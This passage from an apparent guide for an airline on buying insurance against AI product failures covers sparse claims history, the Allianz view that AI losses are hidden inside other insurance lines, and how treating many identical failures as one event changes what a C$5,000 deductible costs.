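Buyers have little claims history for judging these products. According to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026), Allianz says confirmed AI losses remain relatively low but believes that many losses go unreported or end up under cyber, directors' or product liability claims. Most insurers aren't yet set up to track them. The airline should ask how many claims a policy has paid, for what and how quickly. In return, a vendor can offer a well-measured failure rate, which an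 insurer can use to price ordinary losses but not the chance of a faulty update.

The airline should also check whether the policy treats many identical failures as one event. Suppose the policyholder pays the first C$5,000 of each claim. If the insurer treats 10,000 claims of C$812 separately, each falls below that amount and the insurer pays nothing. If it treats them as a single event, the policyholder pays C$5,000 once and the insurer pays the rest of the C$8.1 million, up to the policy's limit.
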